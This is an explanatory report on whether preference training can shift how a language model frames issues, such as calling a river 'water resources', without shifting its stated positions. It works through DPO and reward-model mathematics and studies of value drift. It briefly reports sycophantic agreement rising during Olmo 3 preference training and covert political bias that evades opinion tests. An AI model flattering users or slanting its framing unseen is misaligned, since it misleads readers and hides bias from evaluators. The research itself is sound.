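# Can preference training change how a model frames things without changing what it says it believes?

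## Framing, stated positions and preference training

Preference training is a stage in making an AI assistant in which a developer takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts a language model to make answers like the better one more likely. The aim may be helpfulness or good manners, but the training might also change how the model's answers describe things, including which metaphors they use, who is named as the doer of an act, and what is called a "resource". The question is whether preference training can change these descriptions without changing the opinions in the answers. No published experiment appears to have measured both in one training run, so an answer has to draw on separate evidence about opinions, wording, readers and tests.

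Suppose someone asks two models whether a region should dam its river. One answers, "Yes. Development of the valley's water resources will give the region reliable power." The other answers, "Yes. A company will block the river, and the region will get reliable power." Both answers support the dam for the same reason. They have the same stated position, which is the explicit view a text takes on a question, whether for, against or neutral (researchers also call this "stance"). But they differ a good deal in framing, which is the choice of words, grammar, metaphor and emphasis that presents a matter in one way rather than another. The first answer treats the river as a resource to be used, and the noun "development" leaves out who does the developing. The second says that the river will be blocked and that a company will do it.

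A writer can reverse a text's position while barely changing its wording, or reword it completely without changing its position. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) uses this to build test items. It prompts a language model to rewrite a person's opinion twice, once reversing the stance while copying the vocabulary and sentence structure as closely as possible, and once keeping the stance and values in completely new words. New words do not always change the framing, however.

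Framing and stated positions are both features of text. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman distinguished "frames in communication", the words, images and phrases a speaker uses, from "frames in thought", a person's own understanding of a situation. Here, framing means only frames in communication. A stated position is what an answer asserts, whether or not the model has beliefs.

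### What counts as framing

In a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so that the text favours one account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Salience here means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable information is to an audience. A single sentence can serve several of these four framing functions, and many sentences serve none. Entman also held that omissions may matter as much as inclusions, so leaving out the company is as much a part of the first dam answer's framing as using the word "resources".

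Entman's definition includes explicit recommendations about what to do in the frame, but these are also stated positions. For framing to change while stated positions stay the same, explicit recommendations must count only as positions. Framing then includes the account of the problem, its causes, the moral evaluation, and anything the text recommends only by implication.

Druckman divided framing effects into two types, equivalence and emphasis, and the same division applies to frames. Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words, such as 95 percent employment or 5 percent unemployment, and 97 percent fat-free or 3 percent fat. Emphasis framing highlights different facts. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of families who lose their homes. A politician can emphasize children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters, which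 are different considerations that may both be true.

Only equivalence framing can leave every claim in a text unchanged. Emphasis framing can leave the position unchanged, but it changes which claims the text makes in reaching it. Even equivalence framing can suggest a position that the text never states. Brugman, drawing on work by Sher and McKenzie, points out that logically equivalent statements can convey different information, because a speaker's choice between them is also informative. For example, a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, may be hinting at approval.

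The dam answers fall somewhere between the two types. "River" and "water resources" refer to the same water, which is close to equivalence, but only the second answer mentions that a company is involved. Requiring strict equivalence would exclude this pair and most of what people study as framing. In a review of political framing experiments that Brugman summarises, about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. The question about preference training requires only that stated positions stay the same, even if supporting claims are added or dropped.

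### Framing in the prompt and framing in the answer

Much of the research on language models and "framing" studies whether the framing of a prompt sways the model, not how the model itself frames things. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) define the framing effect as a bias in which a model's responses change with the framing of the question while the evidence stays fixed. They built 54,756 questions from 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and robotics, and tested nine open models. In one of their examples, a person wants to bring a small claim against a retail chain whose local branch has closed. The model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", so its position changes with the user's framing.

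This report concerns framing that comes from the model rather than the user, while the model's stated position stays the same. The user's wording still matters, because a model that echoes the user's vocabulary will frame things differently for different users. Any comparison of two models' framing therefore has to use the same prompts for both.

It is well documented that models frame their own output. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) describes framing as "meaning beyond propositional content" and gives a pair of one-sentence summaries of a news article about South Africa. The human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been on sale as burgers and sausages. The machine-written summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be compatible with the facts, but only the machine-written one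 opens with a judgement of them. Across 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, several large models framed more often than the human writers did. Systems with supervised training on this kind of summary framed less often than their base counterparts, so training can change how often a model frames. However, that comparison did not test the effect of preference training, and the summaries were not scored separately for stated position.

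Some measures of framing also count changes in position. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the four models it tested changed the framing of a source text in about 15 percent of summaries, and one model did so in 34.5 percent. But it classifies framing as positive, negative or neutral. A summary that turns a favourable product review into an unfavourable one changes the position as well as the framing, so these percentages do not measure changes in framing alone.

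### From base model to preference training

A developer starts with a base model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes a base model this way: it "does not answer you. It continues you." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, producing an instruct model, which responds to requests. Next comes preference training, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code.

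Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this order, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) for each stage. A "preference" in this data need not be a human rater's judgement. For many prompts, they took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs for the Olmo 3 assistant models were made this way, and that GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers in a further set from the output of 23 open models. If the larger Qwen model tends to write "water resources" where the smaller one writes "river", that tendency enters the training signal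 even though nobody chose it.

The same work shows why it matters to examine each training stage separately. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference training, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have revealed the change but not the stage at which it occurred. Changes in wording pose the same problem, especially because preference training often targets wording. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists style alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the things preference training is meant to shape.

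### The mathematics of a preference

To learn from pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects a choice between two answers to some underlying measure of quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

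Here $x$ is the prompt, and $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for any answer $y$ to it. The chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. Because the score is a single number for the whole answer, the formula does not separate what an answer recommends from how it describes the matter. When both answers in a pair take the same position, the preference between them must depend on something else.

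From here developers take one of two routes. The older route fits a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers so that chosen ones come out above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

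Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so given the same rewards, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

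The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can aim at the same optimum by minimising a loss computed directly from the pairs. Its building block is a number for each answer $y$:

$$h(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This compares the probability of an answer now with its probability at the start: $h(y)$ is zero if training has left the answer as likely as before, and positive if the answer has become more likely. The loss is then

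$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The average is over all the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Each update pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, most strongly on pairs it still ranks in the wrong order. The loss has no separate penalty term, but $\beta$ still controls how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments. A run in *GAW-PO* (2026) used 0.1.

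At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a lead of one point for the chosen answer requires its odds against the rejected answer to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Small shifts in word choice throughout a 200-token answer are enough to produce this rise, because each token's probability needs to increase by only 5 percent if the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

The optimum that both routes aim at has a simple form:

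$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. It is easy to apply this to the dam. Say that 60 percent of the starting model's answers support the dam and 40 percent oppose it, and that half of each group speaks of "water resources". Let the reward ignore the position and give a bonus of 0.1 to the "resources" wording, with $\beta$ also at 0.1. At the optimum the "resources" wording rises from 50 to 73 percent within each group, and support for the dam remains at exactly 60 percent. So nothing in the objective itself prevents framing from moving alone.

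However, this result depends on the even split. If "water resources" initially appeared in 80 percent of the supporting answers and 20 percent of the opposing ones, the same bonus for wording would raise support for the dam from 60 to about 73 percent. In actual political language, words and positions often do go together, so a reward for wording alone can also shift positions. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested by experiment, especially since real training runs stop short of the optimum.

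### The question in exact form

Take two checkpoints of one model, $\pi_0$ from just before preference training and $\pi_1$ from just after, and give both the same prompt $x$ many times. Each answer has a stated position $s$ and a framing $f$. Framing drift has occurred if

$$P_1(s \mid x) = P_0(s \mid x) \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad P_1(f \mid s, x) \neq P_0(f \mid s, x) \ \text{ for some } s.$$

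Preference training has changed only the framing if the model takes each position as often as before but the mix of framings among answers with the same position changes. In practice, "as often as before" has to mean within a margin set in advance, because two finite samples rarely match exactly.

The second condition concerns framings within a position because each position has its own vocabulary. If preference training made a model oppose more dams, phrases about companies blocking rivers would probably become more common overall, even if its answers supporting dams and its answers opposing them each read just as before. The change in word counts would then reflect a change of opinion.

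One existing study comes close to estimating the second quantity. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) first scored the positions of 13 models on 62 political statements. They then instructed four models to write headlines arguing for or against 11 contested topics, and calculated the share of headlines for each topic and side that used a given frame, such as economics or morality. That share estimates $P(f \mid s, x)$ with the position set by instruction. They compared models and languages rather than checkpoints, so their results do not measure the effect of preference training. Repeating the count on Olmo 3's public SFT and DPO checkpoints would give direct evidence about that effect, provided that a second test, without the instruction, showed that the models' positions had not changed.

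## Three views of what changes when a model's wording changes

Suppose someone repeats the count on Olmo 3's checkpoints and finds that the wording has changed. Before preference training, the model usually answers the dam question, "Yes. A company will block the river, and the region will get reliable power." Afterwards it usually answers, "Yes. While the question is a nuanced one, development of the valley's water resources should give the region reliable power." The later answer is longer and more formal, uses the "water resources" wording and weakens "will" to "should". Is this a change of style, framing or position?

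Published work suggests three views. On the separation view, a model's framing can change while its stated position stays the same, and the framing carries values with it. On the style view, the model has only learned to write in a way that raters like. On the inseparability view, framing cannot change much without changing the position, because enough rewording changes what a text claims. No one appears to have defended any of these views as an answer to the question about preference training. Each extends arguments about related topics, such as bias in finished chatbots, the contents of preference data or the effects of AI editing, so the numbered arguments below are reconstructions.

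### The separation view

The worry behind this view is that a model could pass every test of its opinions and still lean to one side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "covert political bias", where a model takes no overt position but treats matching topics from opposite political sides differently. One of their examples is the sentence "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims." Reordered as "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well," the sentence gives the same facts but leaves a better impression of the speaker.

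1. Two texts can take the same position, or no position, and still differ in framing.
2. A framing can favour one side, or one set of values, without stating a position.
3. Preference training can reward a framing regardless of the position that comes with it.
4. A stated-opinion test scores only the position a model takes.
5. Therefore, preference training can make a model lean while its results on stated-opinion tests stay the same.

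The dam answers and the headlines that Nadeem and colleagues collected on the death penalty in Pakistan both illustrate the first premise. In the headlines, Claude and Gemini relied on moral frames, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured policy frames.

In support of the second premise, Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques in seven categories, and several of the techniques involve grammar or vocabulary. A passive sentence such as "Mistakes were made" hides who made them. Nominalization, which turns a verb into a noun, does the same in "The destruction occurred", which omits the army responsible. "Death tax" and "inheritance tax" are two names for the same tax. "The impact of the failed policy" assumes that the policy failed. Phan and colleagues call these techniques manipulation, but the argument does not require any developer or model to intend the effect.

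Several researchers have defended the fourth premise. Nadeem and colleagues complain that most methods classify stance and neglect how style and narrative framing encode bias. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that political orientation tests constrain a model's answers in a way that most conversations do not, and instead compares the models' own language with that of Republican and Democratic legislators. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues add in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) that many people use models to write headlines and summaries, where emphasis or tone may shift even if the facts stay the same. Bang, Chen and colleagues had already responded to the problem in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) by measuring what a model says separately from how it says it.

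Phan and colleagues compare covert political bias to a finding about race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models made racist decisions about speakers based on their dialect while explicitly disavowing racial bias. If a model's explicit statements and its other behaviour can diverge on race, they might also diverge on political topics such as dams.

The third premise extends the work of Bang, Nadeem, Kennedy and their colleagues, who compared models, languages or prompts, not one model before and after preference training. So far, the premise rests on the mathematics of the training objective, under which a reward for wording alone can leave positions unchanged.

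A critic can reply that any single example has an innocent explanation, since writers use the passive for many reasons and a caveat may be true. Phan and colleagues largely accept this. They write that each technique may be defensible in isolation and that the bias shows only as inconsistency across many examples. In their analogy, someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. They therefore give a model the same request about two counterparts, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and compare the answers. When the pair was Christianity and Islam, GPT-5.5 blamed Christianity itself for various harms, but for Islam it blamed particular laws, governments and extremist movements.

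This reply works well for two-sided politics but less well for the dam. A model that calls every river a "water resource" is consistent, and there is no obvious counterpart that it might treat differently. It has no bias by the standard of the cat-hater, but the phrase presents rivers as things to use, a view many people reject. To cover such cases, a defender of the separation view must make the stronger claim that a framing can carry values even when a model applies it evenly. Entman's definition of framing allows for this because it does not require a text to treat two sides unequally.

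### The style view

The argument that only style changes can start from the answers that raters and reward models choose between. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and reported a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers take much the same positions. Most pairs differ instead in verbosity, tone or writing style. They offer this as the reason that training on these datasets did little to change their models' positions.

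1. Preference training teaches a model whatever regularly separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.
2. In widely used preference data, length, tone and writing style separate them, and positions hardly do.
3. A taste for long, polished or nuanced prose is not a position on any issue and favours no side of one.
4. Therefore, preference training on such data changes how a model writes, but neither its positions nor its framing of issues.

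The third premise is most plausible for a word like "furthermore", which can introduce a reason for the dam as easily as a reason against it. If raters like the word, a model will use it more, but we can't infer anything about the model's view of rivers from that. Much the same is true of headings, bullet points and a courteous opening.

This view also fits a broader idea about post-training. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three kinds of support for this hypothesis: developers can adapt a base model with little data, by updating few parameters, or merely by controlling it while it runs. But it points out that the hypothesis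 never defines its main terms, including "subdistribution of formats". The hypothesis supports the style view if "format" means only length and layout, but it is equally compatible with the separation view if calling a river a resource is also a format. It also doesn't isolate preference training, because "alignment" in this literature often includes supervised fine-tuning.

It is also unsettled whether alignment is entirely superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what alignment teaches. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the models still did worse than fully aligned ones on school mathematics and truthful question answering. The missing part therefore seems to concern knowledge and reasoning, and the results don't show whether framing changed.

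Research on AI editing gives the style view some indirect support. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that finished models make people's writing styles more alike while retaining the core content. A press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says this happens "without changing the overall meaning". But that is a loose standard, because the two dam answers arguably have the same overall meaning, and the dispute is about their difference in framing.

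The weak point of the style view is the word "tone". Raters who like formal prose will tend to reward nominalizations, such as "development of the valley's water resources" in place of "a company will block the river". Phan and colleagues list nominalization as a manipulation technique, along with hedging and "weaponized nuance", which means appealing to complexity when a conclusion is inconvenient and treating convenient conclusions as simple. So a preference for nuance is only a matter of style, with no stance on any issue, if the model applies it evenly. A model that calls dams a nuanced question and wind farms a straightforward one is framing both.

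A defender of the style view would have to show that the spread is even, which Bhatia and colleagues did not try to do. They define a model's values as the stances it takes and never measure framing. They say that preference pairs differ in style "rather than in stance", which separates style from position, but they do not claim that this style excludes framing.

The first premise has a problem too, because a model can learn weak regularities along with strong ones. If the chosen answers are mostly longer than the rejected ones but also mention companies slightly less often, training could teach the model both habits.

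### The inseparability view

Someone may doubt that wording can change so much and leave the position alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, argue that research on AI-assisted writing has documented a loss of variety in language and neglected what happens to the author's intended meaning, which they find that models alter even when asked only to correct grammar. If editing for grammar can do this, training that reshapes a model's prose in general might do it too. The argument would be:

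1. Replacing one description with another usually adds, drops, strengthens or weakens a claim.
2. The position of a text depends on which claims it makes and how firmly it makes them.
3. So a large enough change in wording also changes the position.
4. A careful test of meaning registers changes in claims and in positions.
5. Therefore, preference training cannot change a model's framing very far without careful tests showing it.

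The later dam answer can be read this way. It drops the claim that a company is involved and makes a weaker promise of power. A few more changes in the same direction would turn "should" into "could", add a sentence about the valley's residents, and replace the opening "Yes" with "There are strong arguments on both sides." Each change looks like a small gain in polish or balance, but the last answer takes a neutral position. By rewarding nuance, raters could end up rewarding that position without intending to.

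*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how models rewrite personal narratives, notes that close readers treat wording, register and narrative texture as evidence of an author's stance, and that AI revision may already have reshaped these features. For such readers, changing these features may change the stance a text expresses, even if its conclusion stays the same word for word.

Framing could also affect a model's position because a model generates each part of an answer based on what it has already written, so a framing early in the answer could influence a recommendation at the end. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows that the user's wording can have a strong effect. The average stance of one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, differed by 1.26 points on a five-point scale depending on which side the premise of a multiple-choice question favoured. It is a conjecture that a model's own words affect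 it similarly. Any such effect would also depend on the order of the answer, because a model that begins with "Yes" has taken its position before framing the issue.

Phan and colleagues came closest to a direct experiment when they used reinforcement learning to make one model frame opposing sides more evenly. The model's choices between policy proposals also moved towards the centre, although the training was aimed at framing. A defender of the inseparability view would predict this. But the reward was highest for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, so it could have moved framing and positions to the centre separately. The training also used scores from a judge model instead of preference pairs, so it was not preference training in the usual sense.

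The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. A change in claims need not change the stated position. For example, both answers about the dam are yes, but only one mentions a company. The amount of rewording doesn't determine whether the position changes either, since a stance can stay the same in entirely new words, as in the test items of *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. Equivalence framing changes the wording without changing any of the claims.

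A defender could answer that a position is more than a yes or a no, and that someone who supports a dam built by a named company supports something more specific than "development". This is reasonable, but it leaves little disagreement with the separation view. If "position" covers everything a text claims or implies, detecting a change requires testing those claims and implications, which a stated-opinion test does not do. Both sides could then agree that the framing changed, that the model still said yes and that an ordinary opinion test found no difference, and they would disagree only about what to call a position.

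Abdulhai and colleagues do not themselves argue that framing and position are inseparable. They measured style, emotion and meaning separately, which assumes that these can at least be told apart. They also compared edits by models with edits by people, not a model before and after preference training.

### Where the views part

One answer can contain all three kinds of change. In the later dam answer, "while" is probably a change in style, "water resources" is probably a change in framing, and "should" may be the start of a change in position. So the three views are best read as claims about which kind dominates after preference training. They differ on five questions.

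1. Do stated positions stay put? On the style view they do, at least with ordinary preference data, and on the separation view they can. On the inseparability view they cannot stay put for long once the wording has moved, so steady positions alongside large changes in wording would count heavily against it.

2. Does the wording move? All three views take for granted that it does, and none of them has much to explain if it does not. The disagreement is over which words. If the style view is right, the main changes should be in length, connectives and formality, and they should be about as large on one topic as on another. The separation view requires changes in how a model names people, things and acts.

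3. Is the movement framing? This is the main dispute between the separation and style views, and nominalization and hedging are the hardest cases because they belong to formal prose and can also hide an agent or cast doubt on one side. On the inseparability view the movement may well be framing, but it is also a change in what the text claims.

4. Does it affect readers? If people who read the two dam answers come away with the same opinion of the dam and of who is responsible for it, the separation view could be true and still matter little. A defender of the style view would expect readers to notice the polish, and perhaps to like it, without changing their minds about the issue.

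5. Do current tests see it? On the separation view they do not, because they score positions. On the style view there is nothing for them to see. On the inseparability view a careful test of meaning will register the change, though a test that records only "yes" or "no" may register it late, after the model has stopped saying yes.

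## Whether preference training leaves stated positions in place

A change counts as framing drift only if the model takes each position about as often after preference training as before. In theory, DPO can meet this condition when both answers in every pair take the same position, but training against a reward model that scores wording can easily shift positions. In experiments, preference training on ordinary data usually shifts positions less than SFT, but the shifts are too large to call "minimal".

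### Why the position can cancel out

Treat an answer $y$ as a position $s$ expressed in a wording $f$, where the wording covers both framing and style. For the dam question, $s$ might be "for" and $f$ the sentence about the valley's water resources. The probability of the answer is then

$$p(y) = p(s)\, p(f \mid s)$$

This is a rule of probability and holds for any model. The chance of a particular answer is the chance of its position times the chance of that wording among answers with the same position. (Everything here depends on the prompt $x$, which the formulas leave out.)

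The DPO loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. Splitting each answer into position and wording gives

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \ln\frac{p(s_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w)} - \ln\frac{p(s_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l)} + \ln\frac{p(f_w \mid s_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_w \mid s_w)} - \ln\frac{p(f_l \mid s_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_l \mid s_l)}$$

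where $p$ is the model in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen starting model. If both answers take the same position, then $s_w = s_l$, and the first two terms are equal and cancel. Only the wording terms remain. A pair of answers that both support the dam therefore trains the model to support it in one way rather than another, and the loss is the same whether the model supports the dam in 10 percent of its answers or in 90 percent. If the two answers take opposite positions, nothing cancels and the pair trains the position as well.

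This argument is an idealization because it assumes that training can change $p(f \mid s)$ without changing $p(s)$. The weights that produce a model's position, such as "Yes" at the start of an answer, also produce its framing, such as "water resources" a few words later. An update aimed at the framing can therefore also change the probability of "Yes", on this question or another.

The order of an answer's parts also matters, as it does on the inseparability view. If a model describes the river before it recommends anything, training it to say "water resources" more often also makes it more likely to give whichever recommendation usually follows that phrase.

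The DPO loss on same-position pairs also does not correct such a side effect, because $p(s)$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ both cancel. If an update meant to change the wording happens to raise support for the dam from 50 to 60 percent, nothing in the loss pushes support back toward 50, even though the loss compares the model with its starting version.

### How a reward for wording moves positions

A reward model creates a different problem, because during reinforcement learning it scores answers that take opposite positions. A bonus for wording alone then shifts the trained model's positions if one side uses that wording more, as the earlier dam calculation showed.

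Suppose a model supports the dam in half of its answers and opposes it in the other half. The favoured wording appears in 40 percent of the supporting answers and 10 percent of the opposing ones. Training then triples the weight of every answer with the favoured wording, relative to answers without it, whichever position the answer takes.

| | Supporting answers | Opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
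| Share of all answers before training | 50% | 50% |
| Share of these with the favoured wording | 40% | 10% |
| Relative weight after training | 3 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2 |
| Share of all answers after training | 60% | 40% |

Support for the dam rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.2), or 60 percent, although the reward model never scored answers on whether they supported it. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a bonus of only 0.11 triples an answer's relative weight at the optimum. If training multiplied the weight by ten, support would reach 71 percent. The limit is 80 percent, when only answers with the favoured wording remain, because four in five of those answers support the dam.

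In general, if training multiplies the weight of the favoured wording by $k$, and a share $q_s$ of the answers with position $s$ use it, the new share of each position is

$$p'(s) \propto p(s)\,\big[1 + (k-1)\,q_s\big]$$

Rewarding a model for wording alone leaves its stated positions unchanged only if both sides of an issue use the favoured wording equally often. This may be nearly true of a word like "furthermore", but it is surely false of "death tax", since people who want to keep the estate tax seldom call it that.

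In the example, the framing changes as well. The favoured wording rises from 40 to 67 percent of the supporting answers and from 10 to 25 percent of the opposing ones. The leak therefore changes both position and framing, and it changes framing more.

DPO can change the model's stated position in the same way if its pairs contain answers that take different positions. When raters compare an answer supporting the dam with one opposing it and choose by the wording, they will choose the supporting answer more often, and the pairs will then directly train the model to support the dam.

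### Tracking positions through training

How much this matters in practice depends on the data and the model. Bhatia and colleagues tracked positions through SFT and preference training in Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). They took prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset and rephrased them as questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change action and the death penalty.

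At regular points in training, a model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers. The labels record only which side an answer takes, which is enough to tell whether positions move. Averaging the labels over a topic gives the model's probability of taking each of the three stances. Bhatia and colleagues define drift magnitude as the change in that probability over a stage of training, so a drift of 0.10 is a change of ten percentage points.

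SFT changed stated positions substantially, and the direction depended on the data. Bhatia and colleagues used two SFT datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change occurring within the first 9 percent of training steps. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made the model more neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote the dataset's answers, often declined to take sides.

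They then applied three methods of preference training, DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO), using about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model against a reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use the frozen starting model, and it compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. Because SimPO divides by length, the position terms cancel exactly only if the two answers are equally long, but the remainder is tiny for answers of a few hundred tokens.

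Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their UltraFeedback results below appear to be for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
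| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on abortion, but not the results in the table as a whole. Support for climate change action rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO. These shifts are smaller than the 0.38 shift that SFT caused on immigration, but they are of the same order of magnitude. On immigration, SimPO reduced the share of neutral answers by 0.17, nearly half of what SFT had added. Each figure is an average over only 50 questions, so a change of 0.05 may be noise, but a change of 0.27 probably isn't.

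The probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine combinations of topic and method. These results aren't independent, since the methods shared their starting model, training data and test questions, but their consistency still suggests a real effect. Under PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost probability went to supportive answers, while under DPO most of it went to opposed answers on immigration and climate change. The same preference pairs thus moved the model towards different sides depending on the method, which suggests that the positions in the pairs weren't all that mattered.

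The fall in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback also goes against one prediction of the inseparability view, that raters who like nuance will end up rewarding neutral positions. A plausible reason is that GPT-4o was instructed to count answers that avoided taking a stance as neutral. SFT on WildChat had taught the model to avoid many questions, and UltraFeedback rates answers partly on helpfulness and on following instructions, so preference training may have discouraged evasive answers. In that case, the model mostly started answering questions it had avoided, rather than switching sides. Its stated positions still changed, because users now more often receive a recommendation where they would have received a survey of both sides.

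### Is a small value gap the reason?

Bhatia and colleagues measured the value gap in their preference data by having GPT-4o label the stances of chosen and rejected answers on matching topics. They attribute the small drift to the small gap, and this explanation is an empirical counterpart of the cancellation argument.

To test this, they made pairs with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with every supporting answer as the chosen one and the other with every opposing answer. DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were chosen, and its opposition by 0.46 when the opposing answers were chosen. The shifts on abortion were larger, at 0.84 and 0.90.

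This is good evidence about DPO. UltraFeedback had raised support for immigration by only 0.02, so DPO can move positions a great deal when the pairs differ in position but moves them much less when they don't. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO mainly amplifies positions the model already tends to take and shifts it only partway towards others. That fits their immigration results but not their abortion results, where the shift towards opposition was slightly larger than the shift towards support.

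The explanation fits PPO less well. The table below compares PPO's effect on support when the pairs had a large value gap in favour of support and when they came from UltraFeedback.

| Change in support under PPO | Synthetic pairs, large value gap | UltraFeedback, small value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Climate change action | +0.05 | +0.20 |

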